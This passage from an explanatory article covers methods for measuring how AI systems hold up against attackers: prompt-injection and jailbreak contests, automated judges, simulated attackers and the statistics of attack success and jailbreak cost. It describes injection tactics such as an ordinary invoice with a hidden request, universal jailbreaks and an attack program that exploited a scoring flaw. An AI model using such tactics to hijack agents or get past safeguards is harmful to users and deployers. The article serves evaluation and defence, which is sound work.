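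Some features of the contest pushed the success rates down. The average includes beginners and failed experiments, whereas a criminal can buy an attack that already works. Participants also had only one turn to influence the agent, so the contest excluded attacks that build up over several turns. A skilled attacker could therefore succeed more than 0.5% of the time. Multiplying that rate by the number of emails an agent reads would not reliably predict incidents, because the rate doesn't measure how many of those emails will contain an attack.

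### Later rounds and current models

These rates are for models that their developers have since replaced. Gray Swan has repeated the contest, and Reflection lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In November, Reflection was co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, a contest that pays people for reporting weaknesses, against agents as companies deploy them. This should give a better idea of real products than testing models without their filters.

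In a separate competition in March and April 2026, entrants submitted programs to attack or defend. According to *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), 21 attacking and 20 defending entries competed, along with one of each from the organisers. Entrants could practise on ten scenarios, but the final scores came from 21 others, a sensible precaution against fitting programs to the test. All the programs ran on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, so the results don't rank leading models.

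The leading developers report clear progress. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. OpenAI also replays jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and runs new automated attacks. This is a good combination because the replays show whether old weaknesses have returned and the new attacks can reveal new ones.

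Comparing developers is much harder. In a survey of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. A buyer can't use these results to compare the models.

Developers often report how many hours human testers spent, which measures effort but doesn't show how many weaknesses they found. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers. Reflection paid for 1,500 hours of testing on Beam and used the failures for further training, but its account doesn't include a success rate.

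### Two challenges to Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that screen requests and answers against a written list of what is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but this version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

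A revised version of the filter raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but required 23.7% more computing. The researchers first tested its security with automated evaluations. Quoting the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points together would be misleading, since they belong to different versions.

Anthropic then ran a public demonstration with eight questions for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Most participants failed, so the filters had still made the work far harder, but anyone relying on the first test alone would have been too confident in them.

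Even 0.38 points adds 3,800 refusals per million conversations. The figure also depends on whose conversations the developer counts. Beam refused 2.3% of a random sample of 100,000 everyday prompts. When Reflection tested it, Beam failed to help with 12.3% of clearly harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons, and with 29.2% of legitimate questions that sounded more suspicious. A nurse or a crime novelist is much more likely to experience the last two rates than the first.

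Another Anthropic challenge ended in a dispute over what counts as a jailbreak. HEAL Security repeats the company's claim that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. Within days, a well-known jailbreaker said he had got past the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Fable 5 also passes some sensitive requests to a weaker model, so testers have to record which model gave each answer. Organisers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the questions in advance, along with how detailed an answer must be to count and whether success on one question is enough.

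### Running a contest

How much to tell participants about a defence depends on the purpose of the test. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human attackers full details of the defence, although participants in their own competition did not know that there might be one. Full disclosure suits a test of a general claim about a defence, but a company that only wants to estimate how well ordinary outsiders will do can withhold the details, as long as it repeats the test if they leak.

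The prize rules of a competition affect the data it produces. In Nasr's competition, $200 for each challenge went to whoever had the shortest successful attack, and anyone could take it from them by finding a shorter one. This encouraged people to keep inventing, but also to keep submitting after they had already won, so the number of successes partly reflects how much they refined attacks that already worked. An evaluator who wants to know how many scenarios are breakable should pay for the first success in each, and pay more for scenarios that have gone unbroken for a long time, because otherwise people will sensibly spend their time on the easy ones.

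Participants learn faster if they can watch the agent at work, as they could in both contests. This is realistic for jailbreaks, since users see the answers anyway, but an injection attacker may see only whether a stolen file arrives. To measure how much a company would gain by hiding its agent's intermediate steps, a tester can give one group full feedback and another only the final outcome, then compare their results.

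Hiding the models' names prevents participants from all choosing a famous one or avoiding one they believe is unbreakable. In the 2026 contest, each participant saw the models under random names in alphabetical order, with the first as the default, which spread the initial choices evenly. Experienced participants may still recognise a model from its style, so it is safer to fix the number of attempts as well.

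Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new filter protects an assistant that reads customers' email. It could recruit 60 people with experience of such contests and randomly assign 30 to the filtered assistant and 30 to the unfiltered one, with 20 scenarios each and 25 attempts per scenario. The bank would use invented accounts and messages. After the first round, each group would see its own most successful attacks and try again, since real attackers also share what works. The bank would rerun every successful attack ten times to see how reliably it works. It would also give both assistants 1,000 ordinary customer requests without any attack and count how many they leave unfinished.

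### When the automated judge is wrong

Nobody can read 272,000 conversations, so contests depend on automated judges. Some are simple programs that check whether the agent sent a particular file. These make few mistakes, but they can't tell whether an answer was detailed enough to be dangerous or whether the user would have noticed something wrong. Testers use another language model to judge those questions, but it is open to some of the same manipulation as the model being tested.

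An attacker who adapts will also find the judge's mistakes. Nasr's reinforcement-learning program learned to get high scores against StruQ by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so those attempts showed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. People who compete for prize money also have an incentive to exploit scoring flaws.

A judge's small error rate matters most when the model is robust. Suppose participants make 10,000 attempts on a model and succeed in 50, or 0.5%. A judge that recognises all 50 but also passes 1% of the failures will add about 100 false successes. The reported rate is then 1.5%, and two-thirds of the reported successes are false. On a model with a true rate of 30%, the same judge would report 30.7%.

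Reflection checked its judge against three human reviewers on 600 answers, and the judge agreed with the reviewers' majority verdict 91.5% of the time. That agreement is high enough to compare refusal rates of 60% and 90%, but not attack success rates of 0.5% and 1%. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with one another, particularly about whether a model had refused outright or offered some other kind of help.

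The organisers of the 2026 contest removed the attacker's text from the conversation before the language model judged it, a precaution other testers should copy. The model scored answers from 0 to 10. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on earlier contests, but did not check whether it was the best choice for the new data. Rescoring a few hundred conversations by hand would show how much the results change at 6 or 8.

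Nasr's competition let participants appeal to human judges when the automated check had failed. Appeals are fair to the participants, but they correct only successes wrongly marked as failures, because participants don't appeal successes they didn't deserve. Human reviewers should therefore check the successes, all of them if there are only a few dozen, and a random sample of the failures that nobody appealed. Reviewers should give their own verdict before seeing the model's name or the automated verdict.

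## Choosing between human and simulated attackers

Skilled human attackers are expensive, and some tests, such as stepping in front of a car travelling at full speed, are too dangerous for them. Testers therefore often replace them with a formula that calculates what a self-interested person would do, a program that learns to attack by trial and error, or a language model that plays the opponent. All three can make thousands of attempts overnight, but they can miss tactics that people would use and include some that people never would.

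### Calculating a best response

The formula is the best response of strategic classification, which the lender's applicants followed in the first example. It assumes that people know the rule, know what each change would cost them and choose correctly. In return, the tester needs no participants, only old data and a cost function. Hardt and colleagues mainly study costs of the form

c(x, z) = max{ 0, g(z) − g(x) }

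where g(x) is the cost of being in position x, however a person got there. Moving up costs the difference, and moving down is free.

In the school example, g is the price of the books in a household. Suppose admission is worth 2 to a family and each book costs 0.02, so a family will buy up to 99 books to get a child in. The school has records of six earlier pupils. The three from homes with 130, 180 and 220 books did well, and the three from homes with 30, 70 and 110 did not. The school can use this information to work out who would get in under any cut-off it announces.

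| Announced cut-off | Errors if nobody buys books | Errors after best responses |
|---|---|---|
| 130 books | 0 | 2 (the homes with 70 and 110 books buy their way in) |
| 180 books | 1 | 1 (the home with 110 books buys its way in) |
| 220 books | 2 | 0 |

An ordinary test ranks the three cut-offs in exactly the wrong order. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm repeats this calculation for every cut-off that could change the result and picks the one with the fewest errors.

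*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that with such a cost function, for any two positions, the move in at least one direction is free. This is harmless for books, which anyone can give away, but it matters more when there are several features. In the spam experiment, the cost was the sum of all the changes, with a minimum of zero. A simulated spammer could therefore offset the cost of removing a link by losing followers, although losing followers doesn't reduce that cost for real spammers.

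Best response is still the standard assumption in the field, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) defines the game that way. But *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that when people have only partial information about the classifier, finding the best response can take exponentially many steps, which can be too many even for a computer.

People also make mistakes when they have all the information. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 Americans a bar chart of the true weights in a college admissions system. Participants had to divide ten hours of preparation between two or four parts of an application, such as the CV and the interview.

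| Weights | Parts | Participants who found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2 | 21 of 27 |
| Similar | 4 | 14 of 25 |
| Very different | 2 | 5 of 24 |
| Very different | 4 | 1 of 24 |

When the weights differed, most people spent too little time on the most important part. With four parts, they gave it about four hours less than they should have, and 18 of the 24 spent time on a part where any effort was wasted.

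The study probably understates how good people are at this. Participants earned $16 an hour whatever they answered, so in the terms used here it was a cooperative test. They also answered only once, so they couldn't learn from a rejection. More answers counted as correct when the weights were similar (with two parts, any split that gave neither more than six hours) than when they differed (only eight hours and two), which accounts for some of the gap between the rows.

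Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the best response isn't always a cautious estimate, even if real people game the system less skilfully, because qualified people make mistakes too. If the school announces a cut-off of 220, the family with 130 books has to buy 90. If it misjudges the rule and stops at 200, it loses its place, and the school makes an error that the formula didn't predict. The formula may therefore overstate how many unqualified people get in and understate how many honest users the system turns away.

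### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A program trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used this method to train simulated traffic to endanger a driverless car.

The researchers wanted to reduce the time that simulations spend on uneventful driving. In their basic highway test, a car that drove 400 metres in ordinary simulated traffic crashed about 1.6 times in ten million runs. Estimating that rate to within 30% would take 190 million runs. In the traffic they trained, most vehicles copy recorded drivers, but at dangerous moments the program sets the probability that one of them will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. During training, the researchers discarded the moments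 when no crash was possible, which made up more than 99% of the data.

The car crashes far more often in such traffic, so each crash has to count for less. If P(x) is the probability of a sequence of events in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the trained traffic, then

estimated crash rate = average over all runs of [ P(x) / q(x) if the car crashed, 0 if it didn't ]

For example, if recorded drivers make a certain cut-in once in 10,000 opportunities and the trained traffic makes it once in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. With this correction, 91,000 runs gave the same precision as 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated vehicles. There, 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other replaced more than 20 million on each track, a reduction of around 100,000 times. Michigan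 Engineering (2023), the university's own account, says this makes testing much cheaper. These comparisons leave out the work of training the traffic.

The method is very useful for estimating a crash rate, but it measures ordinary risk despite the hostile traffic, because the correction converts the result back into the crash rate among people who drive like those in the recordings. If commuters learn that the car always brakes and start cutting in ten times as often, P(x) is out of date, and the estimate gives those crashes a tenth of the weight they should have.

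Feng and colleagues also ran a simpler version without the correction, in which the program controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward only when the car crashed. In one of the crashes it found, three vehicles boxed the car in. That may expose a real flaw in the car's planning, but three strangers on a motorway are unlikely to coordinate to a tenth of a second or to wreck their own cars. Rewarding only crashes also doesn't teach a program that a pedestrian can save five seconds by stepping off the kerb, so a tester who is worried about exploiters should reward a simulated pedestrian for saving time instead.

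### Searching for the likeliest failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that a search can almost always find some way to make a vehicle crash, since an oncoming driver can swerve into it at the last moment. They therefore search for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how this search works. At each step, a program chooses disturbances, the simulator applies them, and the tested system reacts. The simulator then reports how likely those disturbances were and whether the system failed. The program loses points for unlikely disturbances, and many more if the run ends without a failure.

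Lee's team used the method to look for near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft, and reported the results to its developers. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for situations where only the new one fails.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The program controlled the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. It found collisions because the car ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road. People would expose this weakness too, if only by accident, such as when a child runs out from the pavement. But the researchers already knew the car was unsafe and were demonstrating the search, so the result doesn't show that the method finds weaknesses nobody expects.

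The way the program judges likelihood is a problem for strategic testing. In Koren's model, pedestrians on average keep the same speed and direction, whatever the car does. Someone who hesitates, watches the car slow down and then darts across would count as very improbable, although the visitors who tested the shuttle at the trade fair behaved much like this. Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic pedestrian to future work. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, add that a program rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure. So if the program finds no failures, the car may be safe, or the search may have tried too few unlikely actions.

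A tester can adapt the method to exploiters by replacing the penalty for unlikely actions with one based on the time, effort or danger each action would involve for the person. The program then searches for a best response that unfolds over several seconds, and it needs equally good estimates of that time, effort and danger.

### Language models that play the opponent

A language model can play a customer or a fraudster for as long as the tester likes, whereas Anthropic's employees got bored with the office shop. Without further guidance, though, a model tends to try common tactics. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues asked language models for hostile negotiation tactics and got textbook ones, such as opening with an extreme offer or appealing to authority, which AI agents handled well.

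To get stranger ideas, the Microsoft team gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects such as Soviet history. The model turned each article into about 12 tactics, roughly 30,000 in total. An AI buyer then used them on an AI seller with ten coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between suited both. The researchers counted a sale below $4 as a loss for the seller. In one tactic, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer says its payment algorithm is mathematically unable to go above $3.

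When GPT-5 played both sides without any tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price that suited both. Against the odd tactics, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Developers have since replaced the two larger models.

The average of one loss in 200 covers a huge number of tactics, so it could understate the risk from a real buyer, who would repeat whichever one worked best. The comparison also doesn't fully establish that oddness was the cause. The buyer in the 1,000 harmless negotiations had no tactics at all, so some of the difference may come from having thousands of varied and pushy instructions, whatever their subject.

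Huang and colleagues argue that human testers rarely try such tactics because they wouldn't work on humans. This is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't test it, because no people took part in the negotiations. But the reporter who convinced a vending machine that it was in the Soviet Union did so without help from Wikipedia, and the researchers themselves cite the Journal's experiment as an example of people being whimsical. The study does show that asking a model for attacks isn't enough, and that a tester should also give it varied material and check that its attempts differ.

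The most capable model isn't necessarily the best attacker either, as GPT-5.5's refusals in the moderation tests showed.

### Seven experts and two search programs

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, used both people and programs to attack a defence against prompt injection. The defence turns any text from outside, such as an email, into a picture before the model reads it. Models can usually read the words in the picture but are less likely to follow them as instructions.

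The researchers hired seven experts through a specialist company to attack AI agents doing banking tasks from AgentDojo. The experts worked for 144 hours at a total cost of about $20,000, or about $140 an hour. They could see the agent's answers and actions and use them to revise their attacks. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one of four models, either as text or as a picture. The cost per successful strategy was about $52.

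Two kinds of program also attacked the models. One used reinforcement learning to write short endings for a fixed message. The other was a group of language-model agents that wrote whole messages, looked at the results and tried again. The researchers then pooled every attack that people or programs had found and replayed them all on every model. There were 42 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table shows how many of them had at least one successful attack.

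| Model | Text: people's attacks | Text: all attacks | Picture: people's attacks | Picture: all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The paper reports these results as percentages and lists 45 combinations for the combined results, but the percentages for these four models are consistent only with 42.

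On GPT-5.4 mini, the programs broke 15 combinations that the experts had missed. A tester who relied on the experts alone would have reported that attackers could break fewer than half of the combinations, when the true figure was at least five in six. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the programs broke none that the experts had missed. This is poor evidence that programs can't help against the best models, because the researchers only replayed attacks that the programs had developed on weaker models, and such attacks seldom work on robust ones.

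The totals also don't show how many combinations the programs would have missed without the experts. In Nasr's competition, people collectively broke every scenario while a search program broke 69%, so human attackers may still be needed.

Some of the successful attacks by experts and programs looked quite different. The experts repeatedly used an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's request at the bottom. In one combination, the text version of the invoice worked on all four models, while more elaborate messages that claimed some authority often failed on Claude Opus 4.7. The programs' published examples look more like technical notices and formatting instructions. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure it.

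The 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 was measured after the researchers told the model that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Under the model's default instructions, none of the reported attacks succeeded, partly because it often put off acting on vague financial requests. A company whose agent is allowed to ask questions should expect a lower figure.

### Which substitute to use

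If an attempt to defeat the system could injure somebody, the tester must simulate the dangerous part of the test. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether the tester can list what people might change and estimate how much money or effort each change would take. A lender can do this for an applicant's bank balance, but nobody can do it for everything a fraudster might write in an email.

| Situation | Main method | What people are still needed for |
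|---|---|---|
| A physical hazard, such as a car at normal speed | A program trained in simulation, with a reward that matches what real people want | Showing, at low speed or in a fenced yard, which tricks they try and how quickly they learn |
| A large population making small adjustments, such as loan applicants | The best response, with a range of costs and some allowance for mistakes | Responding to the real rule for a real reward, to show how many people adjust and how far |
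| A few skilled opponents, such as a gang attacking a bank's AI agent | Human experts, with language models and trained programs to widen the search | Attacking the most robust version, and improving on what the programs find |

A robotaxi company needs the option in the first row to test for collisions, but it can learn most of what it needs to know about delays by using paid volunteers and a slow vehicle.

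If the budget covers both experts and programs, the programs should usually go first. The developer can then fix what they find and avoid paying experts $140 an hour to find weaknesses that a computer would have found overnight. Both should attack the same model. The results on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are hard to interpret because the experts and programs attacked different models.

### Checking a simulated attacker against people

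Suppose a company has trained a simulated pedestrian to delay its delivery robot. To check the simulation against real people, the company has 30 people cross the robot's path repeatedly and pays them according to the time they save. The people who built the simulation must not see the results until it has finished its own search for tricks. Someone who doesn't know whether each trick came from a person or the simulation then sorts all the tricks into distinct types.

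If people found 12 types of trick and the simulation found 40, including 9 of those 12, the simulation found 75% of what people found. With only 12 types, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. A sample this small can be enough to expose a bad simulation but not to prove that one is good. The three tricks the simulation missed are worth examining closely because they may have a common cause, such as a simulated pedestrian that can't turn back or bring a friend.

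The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. If the two searches were independent, the total number of types would be about

12 × 40 / 9 ≈ 53

Together, the human and simulated attackers found 43 tricks, and the overlap between their findings suggests that about ten more remain. The real number is probably higher, because people and programs both tend to find the easy tricks first, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance.

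The company should then describe the 31 tricks that only the simulation found, except any dangerous ones, to a new group of people and offer them the same reward. Tricks that this group can and does use belong in the estimate of how often people will exploit the robot. The rest should go on a separate list of faults for the engineers. The company should keep that list because people can learn tricks from machines. An amateur beat a leading Go program with a method discovered by another program that had been trained to play against it.

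A simulation that gets the amount of exploitation wrong may still be good enough to compare two versions of a robot. To find out, the company tests both versions against people and the simulated pedestrian. If people gain 30% less time from the new version than from the old one, but the simulated pedestrian gains 5% more, the company shouldn't use the simulation to choose between versions.

A lender could check a best-response model by testing whether people change their applications as much as the formula predicts. It could explain its rule to 60 people, charge them for each change they make, and pay those who get accepted. It would use half of the group to estimate how people misjudge the rule, correct the formula accordingly, and test its predictions on the other half. Several rounds are better than one, because people who fail at first may get much closer to the best response after seeing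 a few decisions.

Comparing two searches can also show, without human participants, that one of them fell short. In *Render Before Reading*, a program developed attacks on GPT-5.4 mini by testing them as pictures, and its best message succeeded in 4.0% of cases. A message that the same program developed as text, and the researchers then turned into a picture, succeeded in 21.3%. The search that tested pictures should have done at least as well as the one that tested text, so it had probably got stuck. The remedy is to run it for longer or from different starting points, and to use the higher success rate in the meantime.

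## Turning attack results into numbers a decision can use

A test produces a list of attempts and whether each one worked. The people who paid for the test usually have a decision to make, such as whether to release the system or whether a better defence is worth its price. Using the list to answer those questions takes some arithmetic, and several obvious shortcuts give the wrong result.

### Mixing honest users with attackers

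Suppose a login check wrongly rejects 0.1% of honest users and wrongly accepts 50% of attackers, and one login in 100 comes from an attacker. If h is the error rate on honest users, s the attackers' success rate and a the attackers' share of logins, then

overall error = (1 − a) × h + a × s = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

A cooperative test would have given 0.1%. The attackers make up 1% of the logins but cause five errors in six.

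The share and the error rates have to use the same unit. If 1% of people are attackers, and each honest person logs in once while each attacker tries 20 times, attackers make 17% of the attempts and the overall error is about 8.5%.

The overall rate also gives both kinds of error equal weight. Suppose each rejected customer costs the company $5 in support and each successful attacker costs it $200. A new defence halves the attackers' success rate to 25% but raises the error rate on honest users to 0.6%. With one login in 100 from an attacker, the overall error rises from 0.6% to 0.84%, yet losses per million logins fall from about $1 million to $530,000. A company that looked only at the overall rate would turn the defence down. Reporting the two rates separately is better because readers can then use their own costs and their own guess at how many attackers they have.

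### What repetition does to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for the most robust model in the 2026 prompt injection contest, an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000.

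The independence assumption fails when attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in 20 succeeds on 10% of attempts and the other 19 never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 100 attempts each, only 5% of attackers have got in, rather than the 39% expected under independence. The assumption also fails when attackers reuse what worked. If everyone has a 0.5% chance per attempt until their first success and then repeats the winning attack, 39% still get in, but the average attacker has more than 21 successes in 100 attempts instead of half a success. Assuming independence can therefore greatly overestimate how many attackers get in or underestimate the damage they do.

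Requests differ too, since a model may guard some secrets much better than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, determines how quickly the remaining requests give way. A tester who has made n attempts at each request can estimate the result of a larger number N:

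share broken after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose attackers have broken 40% of requests after 100 attempts each, and the best fit for α is 0.3. The estimate for 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. Assuming the same chance for every request would give 99%. In the researchers' own tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points with this method (their introduction gives 1.25) and 12.04 with a simpler one.

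The ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes simple changes to the text was less successful than a more sophisticated one after a single attempt, but more successful after 15. The estimate of α applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it. The method also assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, so it doesn't account for attackers who learn from their failures.

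Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for successes, independently each time, then after 100 attempts per request it will count 87% of the requests as broken, even if the model refused every time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a real example, in which researchers repeatedly sent a model the same harmful requests, word for word. A check that only looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a language model judging the answers gave 50%, and an informal review by hand gave 42%. Even the lowest figure means that some requests work if a user simply asks again.

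An attacker who wants to steal a single file needs to succeed only once, but someone who wants a model's help with a long task needs the attack to keep working. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between succeeding at least once in k attempts and succeeding in all k. If the steps are independent, an attack that works 90% of the time gets through 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 similarly treats jailbreaks for single cybersecurity tasks as less of a concern, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges.

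### When no attack succeeds

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If none of a tester's attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 attempts without a success give a limit of 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

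The limit also holds only for attempts like the ones in the test. Suppose 30 people made the 300 attempts, ten each. If their skill varies a lot, the test has effectively sampled 30 attackers, and up to 9.5% of similar people might get in within ten attempts. If the attempts came from a static attack set, the limit doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker. In Nasr's tests, for example, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack but not the adaptive search.

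### Hours of expert work

If somebody will eventually break a system, it can be more useful to measure how long that takes than whether it happens. The calculation must include the testers who gave up. Suppose three testers succeed after 3, 7 and 12 hours, and two stop after 40 hours without success. The successful testers took 7.3 hours on average, but the whole group worked 102 hours for three successes, or 34 hours per success. The median time for all five testers is 12 hours, however long the last two would have needed to succeed.

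The UK government's AI Security Institute published the best-known measurements of this kind in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks that would get models to help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one leading model. Another model, released six months later, required a new attack that took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

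That is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaking much harder, but weak evidence of a general trend, because it compares only two models in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and progress was much slower elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break. In an earlier contest, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

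The Decoder reports that in 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5. The better-defended model in the earlier comparison took seven hours to jailbreak, but that test covered a different subject, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures effort in money. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in July 2026. The group split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and combined these into 1,500 variants, 1,000 at random and 500 that an experienced attacker chose. It first tried every variant on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Variants that worked on at least half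 were tried on 24 more requests, and those that passed again were tried on the full set of 72. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert variants | Average cost with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
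| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. This implies that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what $58 buys when it describes an attack that works in every subject. A jailbreak had to work in only one subject to count, and neither search found any that worked on Grok 4.5 in biology.

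For a model with no failures, dividing by the number of jailbreaks would mean dividing by zero. A simplified example shows the way round this. If a tester spends $9,000 on random variants and finds nothing, the rule of three says that such a search would, on average, find at most about three jailbreaks. Each would therefore cost at least $3,000 on average. Timm and colleagues apply the same rule to an imaginary attacker who draws variants at random, tries each on eight requests, and gives the promising ones a full test of 103. Their formula is roughly

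cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants per success

They also raise the estimated cost if the successful variants are near-duplicates. If no variant succeeds, they count three successes instead of zero, so 1,500 failed variants give an estimated success rate of at most 1 in 500.

The resulting $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend far less. Even if only one variant in 500 worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one among the first 50.

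The limit also looks too high for the attacker it describes. It is the same with and without the eight-request trial, although the trial cuts the typical cost for Gemini from $3,300 to $393. If almost every variant fails the trial, the attacker makes eight attempts per variant instead of 103, so the limit should be about a thirteenth as high, or roughly $1,100. The two strong models would still do better, but by much less than the claimed factor of more than a hundred.

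The limits for biology on Grok and Gemini deserve even less weight. When the researchers checked their automated judge by hand, they found it had missed 33% of the real successes in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. The judge probably misses fewer successes by the best attacks, since ten expert variants did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a result of zero in biology may be partly due to successes the judge missed.

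Most importantly, the test left out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues considered too expensive to run on so many variants and requests. Grok's failure still stands, because an attacker with better methods might break it for less than $58. For the models that did not fail, the $14,200 sets no minimum on what an adaptive attacker would have to spend.

OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before the model's launch, often within hours. At $140 an hour, the price of the experts in *Render Before Reading*, eight hours of work would cost $1,120. The Institute's testers had help that real attackers lack, including access to the safety monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on how the filters had classified each message. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the Institute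 expected more testing to find similar ones.

A buyer can reasonably use the leaderboard to rule out a model that fails. Timm and colleagues themselves call it a minimum standard and say that passing doesn't guarantee security.

### Whose effort, and for how long?

These figures arguably depend on the testers as much as on the system. Variants that the expert chose were 12 times as likely as random ones to become universal jailbreaks on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. OpenAI notes that outside testers who return for each new model build up knowledge and techniques. The figures also depend on the method of calculation. By average spending, cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest subject, at $24 per jailbreak. In the calculation with the imaginary attacker, they cost $206, more than any other subject where Grok failed.

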